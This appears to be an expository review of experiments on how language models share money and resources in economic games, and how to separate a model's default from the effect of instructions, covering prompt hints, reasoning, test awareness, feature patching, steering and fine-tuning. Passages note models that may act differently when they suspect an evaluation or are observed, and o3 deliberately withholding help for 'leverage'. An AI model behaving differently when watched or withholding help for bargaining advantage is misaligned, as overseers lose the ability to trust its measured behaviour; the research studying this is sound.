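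Borah built on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which most groups of language models failed to sustain shared resources such as fisheries. In one version, three "peasants" take up to 30 dollars each, and a "king" then sees their choices and may take everything that remains. Borah shows one run each for GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 in which the pool survived to the end. In both, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. This is consistent with a self-interested king protecting its future income, though Borah chose these runs because the pool survived. Across all five GPT-4o runs, the king took an average of 29.7 percent of the remaining pool per round. The last round could account for only about 8 percentage points of that average, so the king must also have taken substantial amounts earlier.

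Other kings took so much that they hurt themselves. As king, GPT-4o mini took about 96 percent of the remaining pool, which collapsed in the first round in every run. Suppose the peasants always take 9 dollars each, leaving 93. A king that takes all 93 earns 31 points and ends the game. A king that takes 33 earns 26 points and leaves 60 dollars, which double back to 120. If it does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth, it earns 317 points. An instruction to maximize the king's payoff would therefore call for more restraint than GPT-4o mini showed. In separate tests, the same model always identified a sustainable amount to take, and all six models tested chose the better long-term plan at least 92 percent of the time. It is hard to explain how much GPT-4o mini took as either ignorance of the rules or skilled service to the king.

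Borah varied the players' roles, the order of play and how much each could take, but kept the prompts neutral about cooperation and greed. No version gave the king different instructions. The results show that behavior changes with a player's power, but not how much a user's request would change it.

### Patience as part of the benchmark

When a game has no announced end, the best amount to take also depends on how much the principal values later rounds. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied this with four simulated electricity users who share a renewable energy reserve. Each user can draw from the reserve, contribute to it, store energy privately or reduce its own demand. Each model's prompt included an instruction to keep its own electricity service running for as long as the game lasted and a warning that heavy use could reduce future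 capacity, but no instruction to preserve the reserve.

The researchers calculated what self-interested users would do at different levels of patience. They expressed patience as a discount factor, the weight a user gives to the next round relative to the current one. Service ten rounds away counts for about 60 percent as much as service now with a factor of 0.95, and about 35 percent as much with a factor of 0.90.

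Depletion here measures how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest. A 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and a 1 would mean it was always empty. In the scarcest condition, the users' combined demand was 20 percent higher than the fastest possible refill. Self-interested users kept depletion at 0 when their discount factor was 0.95, but depletion reached 0.58 when it was 0.90, although their goal was the same.

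In this condition, the language models' average depletion of the reserve was 0.39 for GPT-5.4 mini, 0.46 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.58 for Grok 4.3. Nearly all the resulting shortfall in service came in the second half of the 24 rounds, when the same users needed the reserve. Since the prompt had asked the models to maintain service for the whole game, the depletion looks more like a failure to carry out the instruction than selfish obedience to it.

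Poor planning could explain the depletion. With longer reasoning, Gemini's depletion fell from 0.46 to 0.10, but GPT's rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and Grok's barely changed (0.576 to 0.581). The comparison with self-interested users is also approximate, because the calculation allowed only fixed-proportion policies and assumed an endless game, whereas the models played 24 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

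Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how fast the reserve refilled, the level of demand and the amount of reasoning, but used one prompt throughout, so they, like Borah, did not measure the effect of instructions. Running the same game with a neutral prompt and with one that asks for fairness would show whether the request to protect one's own service contributed to draining the reserve.

### Strategies written under two attitudes

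Willis and colleagues did vary the instructions. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write a strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into computer code. Each request specified a Selfish or a Collective attitude, using one of four words for each:

- **Selfish:** individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish.
- **Collective:** altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial.

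The researchers collected 128 strategies for each word, or 512 per attitude, for every model and game. Besides the renewable pool, they used two contribution games. In the public goods game, contributions double and all players share the total equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute.

To compare strategies, the researchers ran each in four-player games of seven rounds. They recorded how often it cooperated after every possible history of the other players' cooperation. (In the pool game, cooperating means taking the smaller amount.) There are 5,461 such histories, so each strategy becomes a list of 5,461 cooperation rates, which one can think of as a point in space. The measure of separation is then:

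> separation = distance between the average Selfish and average Collective strategies ÷ typical distance of a strategy from the average of its own set

A value of 1 means the two averages are as far apart as a typical strategy is from its own average. A low value can mean that the attitudes had similar effects, or that the strategies written under each attitude varied widely.

| Model | Separation, public goods | Separation, collective risk | Separation, common pool | Cooperation in the common pool, Collective and Selfish |
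|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 51% and 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 33% and 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 67% and 15% |

For Claude and Gemini, separation between the Collective and Selfish attitudes was lowest in the common-pool game. Claude's cooperation rates under the two attitudes differed by 23 percentage points in that game and by 60 in each of the others. Gemini's rates differed by about as much in the common-pool game as in the public goods game (21 points against 25), but its strategies varied more within each attitude in the common-pool game.

 

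Willis and colleagues noticed that the common-pool strategies depended mostly on the level of the stock and less on the other players. This may explain the low separation, though they don't suggest it themselves, since taking less when the stock is low makes sense under either attitude. Another possible explanation is that the measure gives every history equal weight, and three quarters of the histories lead to a decision in the last round. Taking the larger amount is then best for both the group and the player, so a sensible Collective strategy and a Selfish one may agree. Neither factor always produces low separation, because GPT's two sets of strategies remained well apart.

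The experiment has no neutral condition. Claude's separation of 2.0 in the public goods game shows that the two attitudes led to different strategies, but Claude's default could be close to either set or between them. Another 512 strategies written without an attitude word would show how far each instruction moves the model. The attitude words also describe a character, so they aren't a substitute for a client's request.

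A model instructed to serve the group can still produce a poor result for the group. In common-pool groups of 64, Gemini's Collective strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare, even when no Selfish strategies were present. An analyst who looked only at the depleted pool might attribute it to greed, even though poor strategy was partly responsible.

### Contributions that cannot pay

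*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating a default from an instruction. Its game is only a related test, because players contribute to a pool instead of taking from it. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses their remaining money with a stated probability.

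When the probability of loss is zero, contributing reduces the player's payoff and helps nobody. The best contribution is zero whatever the others do, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the model predicts they will do.

The researchers tested five models, playing ten games for each model, prompt and level of risk, with six copies of the model in each game. The base prompt called the pool a "climate account", said what the group had to achieve and twice hinted at an equal split. They then changed it step by step:

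- **No hint:** they removed the two references to an equal split.
- **Neutral wording:** they restored the hints but removed the moral and climate language.
- **Goal stated:** they kept the neutral wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

The no-hint prompt was not run at zero risk. At risks of 10 and 90 percent, removing the hints barely changed the contributions of Claude, Gemini and GPT but raised those of Qwen and Grok. The hints therefore didn't cause the contributions, and they seem to have limited Qwen's.

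The table shows average contributions per player at zero risk. The last column shows the drop from the average under the neutral wording, as a share of that average.

| Model | Base prompt | Neutral wording | Goal stated | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | gap too small |
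| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 73% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 8% |

With the stated goal, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing, so their default of about 20 units was evidently easy to override. Grok still gave away nearly everything, which is poor evidence of generosity because nobody benefited. In other games, Grok also kept contributing after its partners had already met the target. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of these wasted contributions may be arithmetic errors.

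The stated goal had less effect when there was some risk. At a risk of 10 percent, a player who contributes 20 units and reaches the target keeps 20 for certain, while one who contributes nothing and misses it keeps an average of 36. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units, which only a strong dislike of risk would justify. Only GPT moved clearly from low to full contributions as the risk rose, from 7.7 units at 10 percent to 20.1 at 90 percent, where reaching the target leaves a player with more on average.

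In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues also asked the models whether contributing 2 units per round and reaching the target gave a higher average payoff than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Qwen and Grok mostly answered that contributing nothing paid more, which is wrong at high risk.

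This gap between answers and choices is not disobedience, because the researchers asked the questions with the base prompt, which never told the models to maximize their payoff. A model may correctly identify which option pays more without treating money as its goal. Asking the same questions with a prompt that tells the models to maximize their payoff would be a stronger test. The questions also omitted zero risk, and including it would show whether the models could identify that contributing was pointless in that case.

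The game also shows why final-round behavior needs a second check before we read it as self-interest. Under the base prompt, Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups almost never reached the target. It skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when the others' equal shares would have been enough, so it seems to have been following the round number rather than its own interest.

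Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal and never asked a model to maximize the group's payoff. Contributions at zero risk could therefore have dropped because the goal was selfish or simply because it was clear. A group goal would help distinguish these explanations, because at zero risk the group also earns the most when nobody contributes. If Claude and Gemini stopped contributing under that goal too, their response to the selfish instruction would be weak evidence of selfishness.

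## Errors, familiar games and suggested answers as rival explanations

A model's choice may have causes other than obedience or a tendency to share. The model may have misread the rules, repeated what it learned about a famous experiment, or copied a number from the prompt. It may also have answered differently because it reasoned for longer or treated the prompt as a test. If any of these affects the neutral and payoff-maximizing conditions unequally, the resulting difference will look like an effect of the instructions.

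### Misunderstanding the rules

Suppose Maria asks a model to get her as much money as possible, and it still gives Daniel 50 dollars. The model may tend to avoid leaving Daniel with nothing, or it may have failed to work out that giving him nothing earns Maria the most. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can present the same rules in a separate conversation and ask what Maria would earn from several divisions.

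In a study of fairness, it is safer for these questions to ask only about amounts. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), the researchers quiz the model after every match and deliberately use words such as "cooperation" and "forgiveness", which they acknowledge may be biased.

A correct answer shows that the model can calculate a payoff when asked, but it may not use the result when it chooses, as Huynh and colleagues found with some models. A stricter check looks for mistakes in the choices themselves. The experimenter could let the model choose whether Maria and Daniel get 100 and 0, 50 and 50, or 40 and 40 dollars. Picking 40 each gives both people less than 50 each and is no more equal. An option that costs only Maria money would be a weaker check, because a generous model might choose it for Daniel's sake. In a game with several players, the extra option should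 leave everyone worse off whatever the others do.

A related check is the harmony game, in which cooperating is always the better choice. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated every time in this game, while models without built-in reasoning did not. Each model had only one run per condition. A model that cooperates out of habit would also pass this test without understanding the game. Habit is unlikely to explain the result, because the reasoning models' cooperation in the main experiment depended heavily on the other player's strategy.

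Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the payoffs of an ultimatum game to reveal fixed habits. Responders got 40 points for refusing, and each of 12 open models received the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. A responder that maximizes its points would refuse anything below 40. Only a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained to reason, did so reliably, refusing offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepting the higher ones.

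Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. It may have ignored the new rule, or it may have accepted so that the proposer could keep the other 90 points. Telling the model to earn as many points as possible would help separate these explanations. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always earns more. A model that refuses nearly everything will look rational when refusing earns more, so an overall refusal rate is a poor measure of understanding. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger ones may do better.

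Incompetence can also look like unwillingness to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its reasoning, which suggests that it withheld help deliberately. GPT-4.1-mini's output contained a stated intention to withhold only 0.3 percent of the time, and its poor results came from incompetence. The researchers caution that such reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it.

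### Recognizing the experiment

A model that recognizes a dictator or ultimatum game can repeat the textbook solution or the typical human result. Cook and colleagues found signs of both. Phi 4's appeal to commonly accepted offers resembles the human results. In a dictator game, Gemma 3 offered nothing and explained that it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", but this is the textbook reasoning for an ultimatum game.

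The most direct check is to ask the model, outside the game, whether it can name the experiment from its instructions. Bin Tareaf included such a question, but a model that can name an experiment may still work out its own answer. His rule that refusing an offer earned 40 points is more revealing, because a remembered answer can then earn less than a calculated one. Under this rule, Qwen3-32B refused offers of 10 to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Its cutoff was close to a third of the pot, the level below which people often refuse, and it had shown no cutoff in the ordinary game. Only offers between 30 and 40 can reveal this pattern, because on all other offers the model would make the same choice whether it remembered the answer or calculated it.

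Cook and colleagues tried to move models off their usual answers with personas, disguised games and direct changes to the models' internal activity. A persona leaves the game recognizable, and of the seven models compared, only Gemma 3 made offers that depended much on the persona. A disguise keeps the payoffs but changes the story. In one disguise, a landlord may reduce a tenant's rent but receives the full rent at no extra cost if the tenant refuses. Any reduction is a gift, as it is in another disguise, the sale of yen to an acquaintance.

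The table compares these prompts with the plain game in which the model advised Player A. The figures are for prompts without a request for a rationale and leave out the effect of the size of the sum.

| Model | Plain game | Landlord's rent reduction | Discount on yen for an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 16.0% | 53.1% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 25.8% | 12.6% |
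| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 gave over 30 percentage points less when advising the landlord than under the plain prompt, even though only the plain prompt reminded them that their client wanted the most points. In a third disguised version, where a currency trader offers a discount to an institutional buyer, OLMo 2's giving fell to 11 percent at most. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the two currency versions. The Phi 4 models' estimates from the trader version are too imprecise to compare.

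Cook and colleagues conclude from the models' reasoning that the disguises work at least partly by drawing attention away from the academic literature. The landlord story raised Gemma 3's offer, which was usually zero. A disguise could well have that effect if the zero was a recited textbook answer. But a landlord might also have ordinary reasons to please a tenant, so the increase doesn't show that the zero was recited.

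If a model's choices change under one disguise, that is weak evidence that it had recognized the game, because ordinary rewording also changes these choices. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven games without changing the payoffs. They fitted a formula to a model's choices under some wordings, then compared how well it predicted choices under a new wording with how well a formula fitted directly to that wording did. Their measure is 0 when the two formulas predict equally well and can rise to 1. It averaged 0.052 for choices between lotteries, 0.480 for ultimatum games and 0.525 for dictator games.

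The 0.525 figure means that what an analyst learns about giving from one set of wordings may predict little about giving under another. It doesn't mean that gifts changed by half, because the measure is a worst-case bound. An experimenter who suspects that the model recognizes the game therefore needs several plain wordings and several disguised ones, and should check whether results differ more between the two groups than within each.

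### Numbers that act as instructions

A prompt can also suggest an answer directly. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured this effect in their extraction game by filling in an amount for the model before it chose. They tested seven models with six amounts between 0 and 30 tokens and four wordings. Their measure, **net pull**, is the probability that the suggestion adds to its own value:

> net pull = probability of choosing the value when the prompt suggests it − probability of choosing it with no suggestion

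If a model takes 18 tokens with probability 0.20 when no amount is suggested and 0.75 when 18 is already filled in, the suggestion's net pull is 0.55. A negative value means the suggestion made that amount less likely.

Every suggestion began with a line such as "Your extraction this round: 18," followed by one of four sentences. The table gives the net pull of each sentence, averaged over the models and amounts.

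| Wording | Sentence after a suggestion of 18 | Average net pull |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.529 |
| Explicit | "The value 18 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.703 |
| Permissive | "A value of 18 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.415 |
| Instructive | "The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number." | 0.699 |

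The permissive and instructive sentences leave the model equally free, yet their average net pull differed by 0.284. The instructive sentence attributes the number to "the system", and a model trained to follow instructions may treat that as a mild order. However, the explicit sentence doesn't attribute the number to such a source and had just as strong a pull, so authority can't be the whole explanation. In a second game, where players contribute to a shared fund that needs 60 tokens, the permissive sentence again had the weakest pull (0.149), but the instructive one had a weaker pull (0.321) than the neutral one (0.412).

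The models behind these averages behaved very differently. When the suggestion was 18, Llama 3.3 chose it with a probability of 0.99 under the instructive wording and 0.00 under the permissive one. When the suggestion was 26, Llama 3.3 almost never followed it, while GPT-5.1 followed it with a probability of at least 0.92 under all four wordings. Montero-Porras and colleagues included 26 because it matches no benchmark. It would be the best choice for a player who expects the others to take about 13 each, but a player who expects them to follow the same suggestion should take only 7. GPT-5.1 therefore probably did not choose 26 for strategic reasons.

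Suggesting a choice raised its probability by nearly 0.6 on average when it differed from the model's most likely choice, and by 0.25 when it matched. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since a choice that already has a probability of 0.8 can gain at most 0.2. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models defer more to suggestions they would otherwise reject.

These results suggest that a sample answer such as "50" in a neutral prompt can act as an instruction and produce mostly even splits in the baseline. A range may give a similar hint. The prompts for Maria and Daniel ask for a number from 0 to 100, and the midpoint of that range is an even split. Montero-Porras and colleagues did not test ranges or formatting examples, so the size of either effect is unknown. A hint would probably matter most in the neutral condition, where the model is given no goal, and would then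 inflate the instruction effect.

The experimenter can test for this by removing the range from some prompts, adding sample answers of 10 and 90 to others, and calculating the net shift each one causes in the model's answers. If the task needs a formatting example, drawing its number at random for each run at least keeps the example from pulling every answer the same way.

Numbers need to stay the same across conditions even when they suggest no answer. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that scaling all the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, although the incentives were formally identical. The effect varied by model and language.

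### How reasoning changes giving

Models that reason before answering often give less. The best-known evidence comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which compared four models with reasoning counterparts, running each game 100 times per model. The table shows the average gift in a dictator game and the rate of cooperation in a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or contribute them to a fund that is doubled and shared equally. Contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, so a player always ends up with more by keeping them.

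| Without and with reasoning | Dictator gift | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% and 42.0% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% and 29.7% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% and 27.6% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0% and 32.1% | 99% and 93% |

Claude is the cleanest comparison, because only its thinking setting changed. The other pairs are separate models whose training may differ in more than reasoning. Claude's dictator gift fell by 8.9 points, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell by only 6.

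Li and Shirado also kept the model fixed, using GPT-4o, and varied the number of reasoning steps it had to write out. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 percent with no added steps to 33 percent with 15. In one five-step answer, the last step was to "ensure self-interest", in effect a payoff-maximizing instruction that came from the model and not the prompt. In another test, they told GPT-4o to reflect on its answer and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent. That request may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

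In an ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1's minimum acceptable offer was 21.9 percent of the sum, compared with 10.0 percent for V3. A responder that cared only about its own points would have set a lower minimum, so "greed" doesn't describe every result.

Later work partly supports the 2025 finding. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points. But reasoning doesn't make every recent model defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and more than half a million reasoning traces, reports that Anthropic's models cooperated in 69 to 72 percent of prisoner's dilemma decisions and Google's in 8 to 57 percent. A limited search found no study that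 repeats Li and Shirado's dictator comparison with models from 2026.

Switching reasoning off doesn't show a model's own disposition more clearly either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that, without reasoning, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 cooperated almost every time in a prisoner's dilemma, however much of the game's history they saw. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 99 percent when it saw one past round to 25 percent when it saw 80. In some of the other games, results varied far more between runs when reasoning was off.

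The thinking setting therefore has to be the same across instruction conditions. Suppose an experimenter runs the neutral prompt on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and the payoff-maximizing prompt with thinking on, and the model gives 10 percent under the second prompt. The instruction would appear to reduce giving by 31 percentage points, but 8.9 of those points would come from turning thinking on. With thinking on for both prompts, the difference would be 22.1 points.

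Using the same effort setting in both conditions may not equalize how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that this setting often barely changed how much models wrote before answering, and concluded that it acts mainly as an upper limit. A model could therefore reason briefly about the neutral prompt and at length about Maria's request under the same setting. Experimenters should report the number of reasoning tokens in each condition. If Maria's request prompts longer reasoning, that is part of the instruction's effect, but the analyst should know that it happened.

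Reasoning can also change how strongly other parts of the prompt affect the answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, induced sadness had a weaker and less consistent effect on dictator gifts in models that didn't reason first. Dong and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made choices less dependent on wording on average, but more dependent on it in ultimatum games, where their measure of this dependence rose by 0.093. They suggest that reasoning in these games can amplify whatever story about fairness the wording evokes. An instruction effect measured with reasoning on should therefore not be assumed to hold with reasoning off.

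### Approval and suspicion of a test

Developers train models partly on human approval, so a model may share because sharing looks good. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), Mei and colleagues (2024) found that models became more generous in dictator and ultimatum games when told in the prompt that a third party would observe their choices.

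A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to detect. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers treat this count as a lower bound, because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a task outside the three games. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note about a donation biased models' answers. When the researchers added a second note saying that this was an evaluation, the models mentioned testing more often and their bias fell sharply. The researchers infer that unstated suspicion of a test probably did not cause the original bias, since a model that already assumed it was being tested should not have changed its answers when told so. The inference is reasonable, but the second note may also have worked as a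 request to be careful.

Many game experiments tell the model that it is being studied. Li and Shirado's system prompt told models that they were participating in a study, and Montero-Porras and colleagues told theirs that they were in a behavioral experiment. An experimenter can run all three instructions with and without such a sentence. If announcing a study raises gifts under the neutral instruction from 40 to 50 dollars but leaves them at 10 dollars when Maria asks for the most money, the measured effect of her instruction would grow from 30 to 40 dollars, and the extra 10 dollars would be a response to the announcement.

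### What a disguise removes

Disguising the game makes the model less likely to recognize it and may also hide the test, but it can remove the social situation that the experiment was meant to study. Dividing a windfall with a stranger raises a question of fairness, but few people would call someone selfish for selling yen at the market rate instead of offering a discount. A zero in the currency game may therefore show that the model applied the ordinary rules of trade, which is weak evidence of how it would divide 100 dollars between Maria and Daniel.

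Cook and colleagues wrote their disguises to imply increasing social distance, which also makes people less generous. The lower offers could therefore come from weaker recognition, greater distance or a change from sharing to trading. In the yen game, they also varied whether the buyer was the user's best friend or an acquaintance. The discount changed by no more than 2 percentage points for any of the five models tested, and none of the changes was statistically significant, so the relationship between the two people apparently did not determine the discounts.

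One of the landlord prompts also changes the task, because the tenant asks the model to predict how large a reduction the landlord will offer. The answer therefore can't measure the model's own allocations.

A better disguise would keep one person deciding how to share something that neither has earned. For example, Maria's employer could give her 100 hours of free parking and let her pass any of them to Daniel, a colleague she doesn't know. If a model gives less in both this story and the currency trade than in the plain game, recognition of the game becomes a more plausible explanation. If it gives less only in the trade, the market setting is probably responsible. Researchers could also run the same stories with people who have never heard of the dictator game, because recognition couldn't explain a drop in their giving.

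## Evidence from inside the model and from retraining

The tests described so far compare a model's answers. When a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can also change part of the calculation behind an answer and see whether the allocation changes. This can show how a word like "selfish" lowers giving, and whether the same part of the calculation affects the allocation when the prompt contains no such word. Researchers can also retrain a model and test it again with the same prompt.

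### Finding features that respond to "generous" and "selfish"

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues studied has 32. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many signals overlap in them. Researchers therefore train a separate network, called a **sparse autoencoder**, to rewrite the list as a sum of **features**, each a fixed pattern of numbers multiplied by a strength. The autoencoder has a huge number of features but can use only a few for any one list. With this restriction, many features correspond to something recognizable.

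Zhang and colleagues recorded Llama's internal state just before it answered the generous and selfish dictator prompts. They subtracted one state from the other and scored each feature by how closely its pattern matched the difference. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts and kept only the features that scored high and pointed the same way in all nine pairs. The 2,048 strongest, about 0.024 percent of all features, cluster in the middle layers.

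The researchers interpreted these features by looking at the ten output tokens that each one promotes most. One feature promotes "zero" and "0", and another promotes "split" and "50". These may be features for selfishness and fairness, or just for the numbers that a selfish or fair person would give. The researchers' labels don't show which, because they labeled a feature after a single match with a word list, and the lists included "0", "40", "50" and "60".

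### Swapping features between prompts

**Activation patching** tests whether features influence the answer or are only correlated with it. The researcher records the strength of the chosen features while the model processes the selfish prompt, then sets them to those values while it processes the generous prompt. The prompt still contains the word "generous", so any fall in giving comes from the swapped features.

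Zhang and colleagues also sorted the features by the kind of question that activated them. One group was relatively active on math and multistep reasoning, which they call deliberative tasks, and another on more intuitive tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The table shows the results of setting each group to its "selfish" strengths under the generous prompt.

| Features swapped | Fall in average giving |
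|---|---|
| 328 tied to deliberative tasks | 10.3 points |
| 327 tied to intuitive tasks | 1.0 point |
| A random set of similar size from the unclassified features | 0.6 points |

The 10.3 points are about 38 percent of the 27-point difference between the two prompts, so these features account for a substantial part of the word's effect. The reverse swap raised giving under the selfish prompt, and the pattern across the groups was similar.

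Zhang and colleagues suggest a parallel with theories in which people must restrain selfish impulses to share, but they caution that their labels don't establish human-like thinking. Their results don't show that the model deliberates about fairness. The prompt allowed only a whole number as an answer, so the model wrote out no reasoning, and Li and Shirado found that models often give less when they reason at length. A simpler explanation involves features that help produce numbers. These would be active in the deliberative tasks, which included school math problems, and would also affect how many dollars the model gives.

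### Steering a neutral prompt

Patching needs a second prompt to copy from. A **steering vector** stores the difference between two prompts so that a researcher can add it to the model's internal state under any other prompt. *Activation Addition* is an early version that *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) credits to Turner and colleagues (2023). To build their vector, Zhang and colleagues took the 655 features in the deliberative and intuitive groups, multiplied each feature's pattern by its change in strength between the selfish and generous prompts, and added up the results within each layer. They then applied the vector while the model answered a neutral prompt:

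> steered state = original state + α × steering vector

A positive α pushes the model toward generosity and a negative α pushes it toward selfishness. In the dictator game, positive values moved gifts toward an even split and negative values moved them toward zero.

The same vector also changed choices in other games. In a trust game, an investor decides how much of 100 dollars to send to another player. The other player receives triple that amount and may return some of it. The model sent an average of 16.4 percent without steering, 43.2 percent when α was 1 and 2.8 percent when α was −1. Ultimatum offers and contributions to a public good moved in the same directions.

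Positive steering also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as an ultimatum responder. A generous responder has no reason to demand more, so this result fits a vector that represents fairness better than one that represents generosity. It also fits a vector that favors larger numbers, because the "generous" answer was the larger one in all of these games.

To test this last possibility, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles, each with one correct answer. The answers barely changed, so the vector doesn't inflate every number. But a model that strongly favors one answer is harder to move than one choosing among many acceptable divisions. A stricter placebo question would have no correct answer and involve no second person, such as how many of 100 tiles to paint blue. The researchers also steered choices about saving and risky investment, but attitudes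 to risk and delay may be related to social preferences, so a shift in those choices would be hard to interpret.

### A vector taken from a currency trade

Cook and colleagues built control vectors from the whole difference between the model's internal states under two prompts, without using a sparse autoencoder. One prompt described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent", and they repeated the contrast with similar phrases. After the description, every prompt presented the disguised game in which a currency trader offers a discount.

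Cook and colleagues applied the vectors to the plain dictator game in Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, with about 100 answers at each strength. Pushing toward rational optimization tended to move offers toward zero, and pushing toward fairness tended to move them toward half. Gemma 3 otherwise offered nothing, but even it made egalitarian offers under an extreme push. The researchers call the shifts considerable but show them only as curves, so their size is hard to compare with the results for Llama. The vectors had only slight effects in what appears to be the currency game, probably because its story already strongly favors self-interest.

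A vector from a trading story also changes how models share, so it probably doesn't depend on the vocabulary of the dictator game. But the answer in both games is a proportion between 0 and 1, so a vector that merely made small proportions more likely would carry over just as well. Gemma's egalitarian offers aren't evidence of a hidden preference for equality, because strong enough steering may produce answers that a model would never give otherwise.

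### Changing the model and keeping the prompt

Retraining changes the model's weights, so its effects persist, unlike steering, which stops working when the researcher stops adding the vector. If a retrained model divides money differently under the same neutral prompt, the wording of the prompt can't explain the difference, so the model's default has changed.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning (retraining on worked examples) to make two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each was trained on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. In the self-interested version's examples, the player maximized its own expected points, while in the moral version's examples it gave equal weight to those points and to what it would earn if the other player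 followed the same strategy. TheLatter consideration formalizes Kant's test of whether everyone could act the same way.

The researchers then tested both versions in the same dilemma, in a trust game with two choices for each player, and in an ultimatum game where the proposer offers either an equal or an unequal split. They did not test a dictator game. The table compares the retrained versions with the original GPT-4o, the original prompted to be purely self-interested, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and people from an earlier experiment.

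| Player | Cooperates after the other player has | Returns money in the trust game | Offers an equal split | Accepts an unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 33% | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, told to be self-interested | 100% | 97% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, retrained as self-interested | 0% | 55% | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, retrained as moral | 89% | 88% | 100% | 49% |
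| o3-mini | 1% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o always repaid cooperation when prompted to be self-interested, but never did after it was retrained to be self-interested.

The training carried over poorly to the ultimatum game. Accepting an unequal split always earned the responder more than refusing it, yet the self-interested version refused 44 percent of the time. When it could have 15 points by accepting or 10 by refusing, it refused every time. The moral version also departed from its theory, since Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would offer the unequal split and accept any offer. The self-interested version's equal offers are easier to defend, because it guessed that responders would accept an unequal split only about 41 percent of the time. At that rate, an equal split earns more on average. The trust game results are weaker evidence because the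 printed prompt is inconsistent about which of the investor's choices ends the game.

The experiment also can't show that retraining changed the model's baseline disposition, because the ordinary test prompt already instructed the model to choose what it thought would "maximize your points". The self-interested prompt replaced that instruction with a fuller statement of the same goal, which may be why it had so little effect.

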